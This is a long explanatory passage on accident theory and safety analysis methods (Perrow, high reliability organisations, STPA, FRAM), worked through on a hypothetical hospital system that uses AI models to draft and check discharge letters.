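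The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, blamed the operators for cutting back the cooling water. A presidential commission also called their actions the major cause, though it found that poor design, training and procedures had contributed. But consultants to the NRC attributed the human errors to the equipment, procedures and training, not to any deficiency in the operators. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that cutting the flow became an error only in hindsight. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in 1977 when the same kind of valve stuck open. They found the fault before it did any damage, partly because their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of capacity.

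That earlier incident is also the best evidence against Perrow. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox investigated it and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn other plants, but the memo circulated inside the company for nineteen months and went out only after Three Mile Island. The accident is hard to call unforeseeable, because an engineer had already described its most dangerous step. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concluded that management failures explain the accident and that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

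Perrow answered that warnings look clear only afterwards. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no good system for analysing them. The memo's advice was also less obvious than it now seems. Some of the company's experts feared that leaving the cooling water on would overfill the pressuriser. Plants received the new instructions after the accident, but within months following them proved dangerous at another plant, and they were changed back to something closer to the old ones. These facts clear the operators of most of the blame. They give less support to the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident, since a panel that showed the valve's real position might have prevented it.

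### When a safeguard adds an interaction

Perrow argued that adding a safeguard, the usual response to an accident, also adds a part that can fail and interact with other parts. The misleading indicator at Three Mile Island was a safeguard that the plant had added after an earlier failure of the relief valve. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The hospital could run into the same problem if it let the checking model correct mismatches instead of only flagging them. Suppose a ward doctor writes in the notes that a patient should stop taking a drug, but forgets to remove it from the drug list. The drafting model correctly leaves the drug out of the letter, based on the note. The checking model then compares the draft with the list and, as designed, puts the drug back. The new safeguard has introduced a dangerous error into a correct letter.

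Safeguards can also change how people behave. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had a primary and a backup seal in its booster joints. Managers launched it in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup, but the primary seal's failure led the backup to fail too (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

Leveson and colleagues nevertheless reject the conclusion that safety measures always make a complex system more complex. Engineers can leave less to go wrong by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, removing needless connections or building in slack. The hospital could remove the contradiction with an electronic record that prevents a doctor from stopping a drug in one place while leaving it active in another.

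### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded to Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that did dangerous work but seldom had serious accidents. They called these high reliability organisations. For Roberts, an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. The best-known cases are American aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

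The researchers found much deliberate duplication on the carriers. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversaw them. Despite the navy's strict chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could call off a landing. A recollection of this early research in *Organizing for Reliability* describes organisations with different authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency periods. This directly addresses Perrow's dilemma about control, because an organisation that can switch between structures does not have to choose one.

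The researchers credited technical expertise, stable processes, the priority given to safety and a habit of learning from problems. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues later condensed these organisations' practices into five. Staff worry about failure even when things are going well, resist simple explanations, and pay close attention to what is happening at the front line. They prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them, and in a crisis they let whoever knows most decide.

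These descriptions do not show whether the practices caused the good record. The researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same practices. Leveson and colleagues make this objection and add that the organisations had unusual advantages. The research on carriers took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. The technology had changed slowly over decades, and staff understood nearly all of it. Leveson and colleagues also dispute that air traffic control is tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited handovers between sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

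The sailor also had authority only to call off a landing, not to order one. Cancelling a landing is almost always safe on a carrier in nearly empty airspace. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Local judgement works well when one action is safe regardless of what else is happening.

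### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This case should have favoured high reliability theory, because the system had strict discipline, ample money and an obvious reason to put safety first. By Perrow's account, Sagan found the theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and units failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made matters worse, because the organisations had their own interests to protect. Perrow welcomed this as an addition to his own theory, in which he had concentrated more on the structure of systems than on the politics inside them.

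As Leveson and colleagues point out, the same history of near misses may show how lucky the country was or how well its defences worked. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, but that is a short time over which to judge the risk of such a rare event. If the true rate were one detonation a century, which few people would call safe, the chance of seeing none in sixty years would be about 55 per cent. The near misses are more informative than the absence of a detonation because they show whether the organisations corrected what had gone wrong. Sagan's evidence on that point is fairly damaging to the optimists' case.

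### Can anyone test the theory?

*The limits of normal accident theory* (Hopkins, 1999) argued that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers policymakers little help. Perrow had partly conceded the point about coverage. He did not regard the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

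Perrow defines complexity mainly by examples and a long list of features, with no rule for combining them. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time and coupling through shared data, and treat each differently. Perrow also gives each industry a single position on the chart, although designs within an industry vary. He counts space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers deliberately keep their designs loosely coupled.

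They also object that accident rates do not match the chart. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but have a very good safety record, while manufacturing is in the opposite corner but includes refineries and chemical plants, which have a bad record. This argument is weaker, because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and his theory is about one rare type of accident, not the total number of accidents.

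But that defence makes the theory hard to refute. A good safety record does not count against it, because system accidents are rare, and a bad record may consist of component failures instead. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot also predict those accidents. He proposed measuring the two properties independently and trying the scheme on new systems. He later cited Wolf and Berniker's 1999 study of petrochemical plants, which did this and, in his view, supported the theory.

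Leveson and colleagues criticize the theory but call its identification of complexity and coupling a substantial contribution. They want analysts to apply these ideas to particular designs that share the same hazard. Analysts can then use the chart to compare two versions of one system.

### The hospital on the chart

Perrow names hospitals among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and a summary of *Normal Accidents* by AHRQ, the American government's agency for healthcare research, calls them the only tightly coupled organisations in healthcare. An operating theatre may be tightly coupled, but the handling of discharge letters is less so.

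The hospital's letter system is complex because the same record feeds both models, signed letters return to the record, and the checker affects how carefully clinicians read. But the system is fairly loosely coupled when a clinician reads every draft, because a doubtful draft can wait an hour while the clinician rings the ward, and someone can type the letter by hand if the software fails.

Now suppose the hospital sends each letter automatically as soon as the checker passes it, and the family doctor's software copies the new drug list into the patient's prescriptions. Most of the interactions remain, except the one that involved clinicians becoming careless, because clinicians no longer review the letters. The biggest change is the loss of slack. The hospital discharges about 55 patients a day on average, so a faulty update on a Friday evening that nobody notices until Monday morning could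 affect roughly 140 letters. Before, the drafts would have waited for clinicians, who would probably have noticed a problem after reading several.

Automatic sending thus moves the system up the chart towards nuclear plants, though it stays well short of them. A wrong prescription usually takes days to do harm, whereas the steam generators at Three Mile Island boiled dry in under two minutes. The chart doesn't show how many more patients would be harmed, and estimating that would still require the beta factor or an event tree.

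The hospital has to decide who may stop the system. A family doctor or ward clerk is likely to notice the first strange letter, but only the hospital's software team can see whether all the letters are affected. The hospital could let anyone halt the letters, as aircraft carriers let anyone halt a landing. But a missing letter is not safe in the way a cancelled landing is, because the family doctor may go on prescribing a drug that the ward has stopped. The hospital would therefore need a backup, such as staff who can telephone urgent changes to family doctors.

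### From reactors to AI

Writers on AI have used both theories, mostly before AI agents came into wide use. Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*, argued that even narrow-purpose AI systems often work in opaque, tightly coupled networks and competitive settings, so errors can cascade before anyone detects them. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied Perrow's framework to AI. They expected coupling to tighten as more algorithms interact directly, and thought a normal accident would eventually happen.

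Thomas Dietterich (2018) started from the other theory in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high reliability organisation. The practices he had in mind seem worth copying, and an organisation that looks for small anomalies is more likely to catch a bad update. But the carriers had decades of slow change and crews who understood their equipment almost completely. A hospital lacks both conditions if its drafting model changes several times a year and the model's developer cannot fully explain how it works.

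The forecast of an inevitable AI accident assigns one degree of complexity and coupling to a whole technology, which is the same weakness Leveson and colleagues found in Perrow's chart. The hospital's two arrangements use the same models, but an error can spread much faster in one than in the other. Perrow's definition of a system accident also leaves out some cases that matter for AI, because it requires several failures. The family doctor overlooked an urgent blood test in four accurate pages, even though no component had broken earlier in the process.

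## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, wanted to explain accidents like the overlooked blood test, where every part did its job and a patient could still come to harm. She developed a general model of how accidents happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe while something keeps its behaviour within limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic control enforces this. An accident happens when the enforcement is inadequate. This can happen because a part breaks, or because working parts affect each other in a way that nobody planned for.

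System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that analysts use to look for such gaps in control before an accident.

### When nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of accidents in which no part failed. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors on its legs signalled touchdown so that the software could shut the engines off, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded in the air. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had it start early to even out the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

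In a less tragic example, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries carry many cars in that region, and a parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

In both cases the components were reliable but the system was not safe. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguish reliability from safety. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each part of a system could fail, also finds failures that endanger nobody. Fault trees cover scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe. STPA covers those scenarios as well as unsafe ones in which nothing is unreliable.

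STAMP therefore includes component failures as one cause among several. It also treats maintenance procedures, insurance, workplace culture and the law as controls on behaviour, along with machine interlocks. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the system theory behind STAMP from complexity theory, which grew out of it later to explain adaptive, non-linear behaviour in nature and society. They think system theory is enough for engineering, even for designing organisations, but that is debatable for a hospital whose clinicians keep changing how they read the drafts.

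### Step one: losses and hazards

An STPA analysis begins with the losses that the people affected by a system would find unacceptable. A loss can be an injury, but it can also be a leak of private information or damage to a reputation. The hospital might choose three:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury.
- L-2: Confidential information reaches the wrong person.
- L-3: Family doctors stop trusting the hospital's letters.

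The analyst then draws a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can control, and lists the hazards inside it. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Engineers cannot control the wind or, often, the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

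The family doctor's practice is outside the hospital's system boundary. The hospital controls what it sends to the doctor and when, but not what the doctor does with it.

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H-1: The hospital's latest letter does not match the patient's current treatment | L-1, L-3 |
| H-2: The family doctor has no letter when the patient next needs a decision about treatment | L-1, L-3 |
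| H-3: A letter contains another patient's details | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| H-4: A letter does not make an urgent task easy to find | L-1 |

No hazard in the table mentions the drafting model, the checking model or a careless clinician. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave components out at this stage, because naming one cause too early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They also suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify the dangerous state.

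STPA is stricter than the hospital's event tree because it assumes a worst-case environment. The event tree assumed that family doctors query half of the serious errors that reach them, which halved the estimated harm. STPA treats a wrong letter as a hazard however alert the family doctor is.

At this stage, the analyst writes safety constraints without specifying solutions. The first type inverts each hazard, so H-1 becomes "the hospital's latest letter must match the patient's current treatment". The second type covers what to do if the hazard occurs anyway: "if a letter does not match, the hospital must find out and correct it before the family doctor acts on it".

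### Step two: who controls what

The analyst next draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. A controller issues control actions to the thing it controls and gets feedback from it. To choose an action, the controller needs a picture of the current situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. For a person this is a mental model, and for software it is a set of stored values. Thomas (2024) uses these terms to explain the Mars lander crash. The feedback (a touchdown signal) was false, so the process model (the spacecraft is on the ground) was wrong, and the control action (shut off the engines) caused the crash.

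Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The table lists the hospital's controllers in order of authority.

| Controller | Control actions | What it needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software team | Write the system prompt; accept a model update; order extra checks; suspend the system | Whether the letters are still accurate | A monthly audit |
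| Clinician | Request a draft; correct it; sign it; withdraw a letter | The patient's current treatment | The draft; the checking model's flags; the record, if the clinician opens it |
| Letter software, including both models | Produce a draft; send the signed letter | What the current record contains | The record at the moment of the request |

The analyst derives the third column from each controller's responsibilities and uses it to work out what feedback the controller must have. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's brake controller, which has to pulse the brakes during a skid. To detect that the aircraft is skidding, it needs feedback on the speed of the wheels.

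An arrow in the diagram does not mean that people obey the control it represents. If the hospital has a rule that clinicians read every draft in full, the diagram includes that rule without assuming that clinicians follow it.

Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, and feedback that goes to somebody who cannot act on it. The hospital has both problems. When a family doctor rings about an odd letter, a ward clerk takes the call, but only the software team can change the system prompt, and they never hear about it. The clinician also isn't told whether the record has changed since the letter software produced the draft.

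### Step three: four ways to be unsafe

The analyst then asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities: the controller may fail to give an action that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop a potentially safe one too soon or continue it too long. A full entry for an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, which of the four possibilities applies, the circumstances and the hazard.

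| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician does not sign a letter for a patient whose drugs the ward has changed | H-2 |
| Given | The clinician signs a letter whose drug list differs from the patient's current treatment | H-1 |
| Too early or too late | The clinician signs before the final ward round, when doctors may still change the treatment | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | After a model update, the software team ends its extra checks before any patient with kidney disease has gone home | H-1 |

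The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time. Signing takes only a moment, so the analyst would write "not applicable" for it and give that reason.

Most of these actions are part of somebody's normal job and are unsafe only in certain circumstances. The same is true of the instruction that summaries must leave nothing out. "The software team requires complete summaries when patients' stays are long and complicated" is an unsafe control action that leads to H-4. An analyst who has already written down H-4 can find what led to the four-page letter by asking which of the software team's actions could cause that hazard.

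### Step four: a wrong letter from parts that all worked

In the last step, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could happen. The cause might be a failed component, but it might also be a missing requirement, a design error, or feedback that is wrong, late or absent. The following scenario leads to the second entry in the table, signing a letter that has the wrong drug list.

At 10:00 a clinician requests a draft for a patient who will go home that afternoon. The record and the draft both list potassium tablets. At 10:05 the checking model compares the two and finds no mismatch. At 11:30 a blood test shows that the patient's potassium is too high, which can disturb the heartbeat. A ward doctor stops the tablets and enters the change in the record straight away. At 14:00 the clinician opens the draft. It is clearly written, includes a note that the check found no mismatches,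 and agrees with what the clinician remembers from the morning round. The clinician reads all of it and signs. A week later the family doctor renews the potassium tablets.

The drafting model copied the record correctly, and the checking model was right that the draft matched the record. The ward doctor updated the record promptly, and the clinician followed the rule to read the whole draft. But the clinician's process model included the false belief that the draft matched the current record. That belief was based on feedback that was almost four hours old and had no timestamp.

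None of the basic events in the hospital's fault tree occurred here. The tree has a branch for a change that nobody recorded, but the ward doctor did record this one. STPA narrows the search for the missing event, but the analyst still has to find it by asking what the clinician needs to know, where that information comes from and how it could be out of date.

Analysts also look for scenarios in which a controller provides the right control action but it has no effect. Suppose the clinician notices the mistake, withdraws the letter and signs a corrected one, but the letters arrive in the wrong order and the family doctor's screen shows the older one on top.

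From such scenarios the analyst derives more specific constraints, each of which names who must do what:

1. The letter software must refuse a signature if the patient's drug list has changed since the draft.
2. The checking model must repeat its comparison when the clinician signs, and the screen must show the time of the comparison.
3. If a patient's treatment changes after the signature, the letter software must alert the ward, and the ward must send a correction.
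4. The software team must continue its extra checks after a model update until they have covered patients with kidney disease.
5. The letter software must put any urgent task for the family doctor at the top of the letter.

The first constraint gives the letter software a new control action, refusing a signature, which the analyst has to take back through the third step. Perrow warned that a safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest, and the analyst can check for such interactions before anyone installs the safeguard. If the software refused a signature after any edit to the record, including a note about meals, some letters might not go out for days (H-2), so the constraint mentions only the drug list. The analyst would have to revise the constraint again, because this is too narrow and a late change to a follow-up appointment would not trigger a refusal.

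### STPA on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, were among the first to examine how well STPA suits AI. They applied it to a linear regression model being developed in the Netherlands to predict blood infections in premature babies, a learning algorithm from Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards.

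The lead author carried out the analyses. For the infection model, she met its developers and worked mainly from a published paper. For the insulin system, she held monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months. For the image software, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Rismani and colleagues then turned what they had learned into a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), and revised it after trying it with students in a graduate course.

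Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over to AI, with some changes. The list of losses had to be longer because the artists cared about creativity and diversity as well as safety. Drawing the boundary around a process, such as preparing the training data, worked better than drawing it around a model, because developers choose the data but have little control over what the model learns from it. They also added a type of loss scenario in which a model gains new abilities or uses after the analysis and the safeguards do not keep up.

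The analysis of the image software found 47 possible unsafe control actions: 22 in preparing training data, 16 in combining several models into one product, and 9 in an artist's use of it. Many involved teams that did not coordinate. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might be too busy to deliver its rules for filtering the data, so the product team would go ahead with old filters. The product team also got no feedback from the classifier that screened finished images. Testing the image model alone would not have revealed either problem.

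A component's place in the control structure can also change. The infection alert supports a doctor's decision as long as the doctor is free to ignore it. If the hospital makes doctors act on every alert, the software is in effect controlling the doctor. The model that checks discharge summaries could also end up controlling clinicians if managers allowed so little time per summary that clinicians could only approve what the model had passed.

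These results are good evidence that someone can apply STPA to an AI system and learn from it, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm. The same person did the analyses and helped judge how useful they were, and the study did not follow the systems to see whether the predicted problems occurred. Rismani and colleagues add that three cases cannot represent all of AI, and none of theirs involved an AI agent. They also point out that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which leaves out much of how people work together. For example, two clinicians discussing a difficult patient influence each other without either being in control.

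In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the same ideas to a larger concern, loss of control of AI. AI researchers use the term for several things, from an AI system suddenly escaping human direction to a society gradually coming to depend on AI. Barrett and colleagues tried to bring these meanings together by examining how the characteristics of AI could weaken each part of a basic control loop, including the controller, its process model, the controlled process and the sensors. They produced a set of prompts for people who run systems that include AI.

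They considered only one simple kind of control loop, during normal operation. They left out multi-agent systems, self-modifying AI, systems with no single controller, and the question of whether an AI's goals match human values. They also call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI more capable than people. The word "control" is also a difficulty, because in STAMP any system that breaks a safety constraint has lost control, so the letter about potassium tablets would count. That is very different from an AI system that nobody can shut down, and an analysis that works for the first may not help much with the second.

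### Does it find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios found by older methods such as fault trees, event trees and FMEA, plus many more, and took much less time and money. In some of the comparisons, the analysts studied a system that had already had an accident they did not know about, and only STPA found its cause.

This is the developers' own summary of the evidence, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on STAMP. Counting scenarios also favours whichever method produces the longest list, unless someone checks how many of the extra ones could happen. The tests with an undisclosed accident are more convincing, because they have a right answer that the analysts did not choose. Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models before they wrote PHASE. They found STPA more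 structured and better at identifying hazards that arise from the way a company organises its work, but they too were judging their own analyses.

A common objection to STPA is that the results depend on who does the analysis. In the hospital, one analyst might put the family doctor inside the boundary and another might leave out the software team, so they would find different scenarios. Rismani and colleagues accept this and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. That would help, though it multiplies the work. Fault trees have a similar weakness, since somebody has to decide what goes in them.

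STPA also doesn't estimate how likely anything is. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities require events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and that the behaviour of software and people doesn't. This goes too far, because the hospital did measure how often clinicians miss planted errors, even if that rate may later change. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but this doesn't help the hospital much, because all four hazards can injure a patient. A report by VTT, a Finnish research centre, includes an extension to STPA for prioritising its results, so other users have evidently needed a way to rank them too.

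The hospital could combine the two approaches by using STPA to decide what to count. The software stores the times of drafts, signatures and changes to the record, so the hospital could search for cases of the potassium scenario. Suppose the drug list changed between draft and signature for 100 of last year's 20,000 letters, and one change in ten was serious. If clinicians noticed none of them, the hospital sent ten dangerous letters, compared with the one a year that it expected from missing record entries. This problem, which was missing from the fault tree, would then be the first to fix.

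No analyst can show that an STPA analysis is complete. Going through the four kinds for every control action covers only the actions in the diagram, and the possible causes of each unsafe one are open-ended. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. In a tutorial, Thomas (2024) reported that users had tested the new approach for eight years. It should make omissions within the diagram easier to spot, but a controller that nobody drew would still be missing. Rismani and colleagues make a more modest claim for the first step of PHASE, which is that it cannot ensure that an analyst thinks of every harm, but it puts the losses in a written list, so other people can see what is absent and object. Kaplan and Garrick reserved a category for scenarios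 that nobody had listed, but STPA has no equivalent, so a reader could easily mistake a long table for a complete one.

STPA also takes a lot of work. Suppose a fuller version of the hospital's diagram has 12 control actions. The analyst has to consider 48 combinations of an action and a kind of error. If 30 of these are possible, and each has the two to five loss scenarios that Rismani and colleagues consider typical, the hospital has between 60 and 150 scenarios to write and review. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram before the design is final and adding detail where it matters. This saves a lot of effort on a new aircraft, but less on a system whose drafting model changes several times a year, because each update may require the hospital to revisit part of the analysis.

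### Handing the analysis to a language model

Several groups have tried using language models to fill in the dozens of similar table entries in STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and kind of error. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Other software checks the result for faults such as vague constraints and blocks the report's release until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for overriding the block.

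Tetteh and colleagues tried five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to 183 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When they repeated the test with the other four models, each gave fairly similar numbers from run to run. The software fixes the number of slots once the diagram exists, so the gap between models must come from how many controllers and actions each put in the diagram, or from how often it answered "not applicable". A larger number is not necessarily better, since some of the 183 could be trivial or repetitive. But two hospitals that used the same tool with different models could get very different analyses of the same system.

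The tool is itself a system that could contribute to an accident, so Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to it. They identified several hazards:

- The tool might not log a request to the language model, leaving no record of where a result came from.
- It might attribute two parts of an analysis to different versions of a model.
- Its governing instructions might change between runs.
- When comparing two models' answers, it might report total disagreement only because they used different names for the same controller.
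- It might email a report that still contained errors.
- Someone might tamper with the description of the system and so steer the analysis.

None of these depends on the language model being bad at hazard analysis. Tetteh and colleagues used them to derive eight principles, such as logging every request and recording the exact model version, and built each one into the software.

Tetteh and colleagues then tested whether language models would arrive at the same eight principles by analysing the tool's description. A pair of strong models covered all eight and a weaker pair covered three, but the models' instructions already contained the principles, so this is weak evidence that they can find the principles themselves. The weaker pair did better without instructions, covering 4.7 of the eight on average over three runs. The researchers measured coverage by searching the text for keywords.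 They report that an earlier result, in which stronger instructions gave better coverage, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

Another of their experiments is more useful to anyone building such a tool. They wrote 20 requests likely to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards or overconfident conclusions, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.03 without special instructions, 1.05 with a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 rules written specifically for STPA.

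No practising safety engineer has independently scored any of these analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 unsafe control actions an expert would keep or what an expert would add. If the hospital used a language model to analyse its letter system, a model from the same family as the drafting model might overlook the same problems, in which case the analysis and the system would share a common cause of failure.

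## Drift, ordinary variation and the FRAM method

An STPA diagram shows how people and software should control a system at the time when the analyst draws it. But people keep changing how they work, and a safeguard that was strong in January may be weak by December even if nobody decided to weaken it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain why such changes tend to go in one direction. (Norman Rasmussen, who led the Reactor Safety Study, was a different person.)

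### How work moves towards the boundary of safety

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that staff will not accept, and unsafe operation. Between these boundaries people have plenty of freedom, because instructions cannot cover every situation, and they keep trying small changes. The changes would go in all directions, like the random movements of gas molecules, except that managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work towards the boundary of unsafe operation.

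Each step in a drift can be reasonable. Suppose the hospital's clinicians complain about trivial flags, so the software team sets the checking model to ignore small differences in wording. Clinicians see fewer flags, conclude that the drafts have improved, and start reading them faster. A ward manager notices that letters now take less time and schedules fewer hours for them. Each decision is sensible if the other safeguards are as strong as they used to be, but nobody involved can see whether they are.

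Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of defence were especially prone to this. When someone weakens one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on what people in other departments have already done. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had also moved it to a route with a different type of berth and put its crew under time pressure, which changed how they docked. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and were each trying to save money. Rasmussen argued that in such a situation, preventing the final mistake would probably only delay the accident until another mistake set it off.

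He also thought that investigators learn little from finding a broken rule. Staff almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working to rule". After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule.

Rasmussen and his colleague Svedung developed AcciMap to trace the decisions behind an accident. It is a diagram that arranges causes by level, from equipment at the bottom to government at the top. One of their diagrams covers a truck accident that spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The lower levels show the road and weather conditions, the truck's speed and the ruptured tank. The higher levels show the transport company's schedules, the local authority's road maintenance, the regulations on dangerous goods and national transport policy. Investigators mostly use AcciMap after an accident, when they know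 which event to work back from.

Rasmussen's evidence for drift has a similar limit. He relied on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and such reports cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressures without having an accident. His picture of the three boundaries also has no units, so a manager cannot use it to work out how close an organisation is to the boundary of unsafe operation.

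He argued that a wider safety margin may not last, because people adapt and use it up, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the effort. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. The hospital could do this by telling clinicians each month how many planted errors they had missed.

### Modelling work that goes well

An analyst using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) models everyday adjustments before they contribute to an accident. Erik Hollnagel, who developed FRAM, bases it on the idea that work succeeds and fails for the same reasons (*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, 2018). People rarely have all the time and information a task needs, so they adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough. An analyst should therefore find out how a job normally succeeds before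 asking why it failed.

Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined", which managers design and write into procedures, from "work as done". The hospital's managers imagine that clinicians read every draft in full, but clinicians might read the drug list closely and skim the rest. To learn how work is actually done, Hollnagel recommends interviewing people at their workplace about daily routines, such as what they do when information is missing. People asked only about accidents might not mention habits they take for granted.

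Researchers have used FRAM on problems close to the hospital's. *Hospital discharge of the elderly*, a 2014 observational study, described what staff did rather than what official procedures prescribed. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* mapped what has to happen for a patient to leave intensive care before 16:00.

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are activities that produce a result. Each has up to six aspects. The table shows them for one function in the hospital, "to sign the letter".

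| Aspect | Meaning | For "to sign the letter" | Function at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A checked draft | To check the draft |
| Output | The result | A signed letter | To renew prescriptions |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A completed final ward round | To hold the ward round |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The clinician's time | To plan shifts |
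| Control | What guides or regulates it | The rule about reading drafts in full | To write the hospital's rules |
| Time | When or for how long it must happen | The hour when the patient's transport leaves | To book transport |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an input, precondition, resource, control or time for the other. The model shows every possible coupling, but only some are active on a given day. To keep the model from growing indefinitely, the analyst treats some functions as background and assumes they stay constant during the period of interest. In the hospital, writing the rules could be a background function for a one-week study, but not for a five-year one.

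The analyst then describes how each output varies. It can come too early, on time, too late or never, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Hollnagel calls an output acceptable if the next function can use it after some adjustment. That adjustment may make the next function's output later or less precise. Functions can also absorb variation, as when a clinician spots an unclear dose and corrects it.

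Hollnagel uses the term "functional resonance" for several ordinary variations reinforcing each other enough for people to notice. He takes the name from mechanical resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency produce large swings. The analogy is loose, since the functions in a FRAM model have no resonant frequency to calculate. Hollnagel describes the method as mainly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express this kind of variation in numbers. Cambrensis (2024) describes later software that lets analysts enter numerical variation and follow its effects from function to function.

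### One bad week in the hospital

Suppose that in an ordinary week the hospital produces three drafts from a drug list that a ward doctor has not yet updated. The doctor has already written the change in the notes, so the notes and the list disagree. The drafting model follows the list but marks the disagreement in nine such drafts out of ten, and clinicians look into every mark. When there is no mark, they miss the error three times in ten. The expected number of wrong letters a week is

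3 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.09

or between four and five a year. Then three things change in the same week:

- The ward is short of doctors, so they update drug lists later in the day. This is still within the hospital's same-day rule, but six drafts now use an outdated list.
- The software team accepts a model update. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but it leaves three disagreements in ten unmarked.
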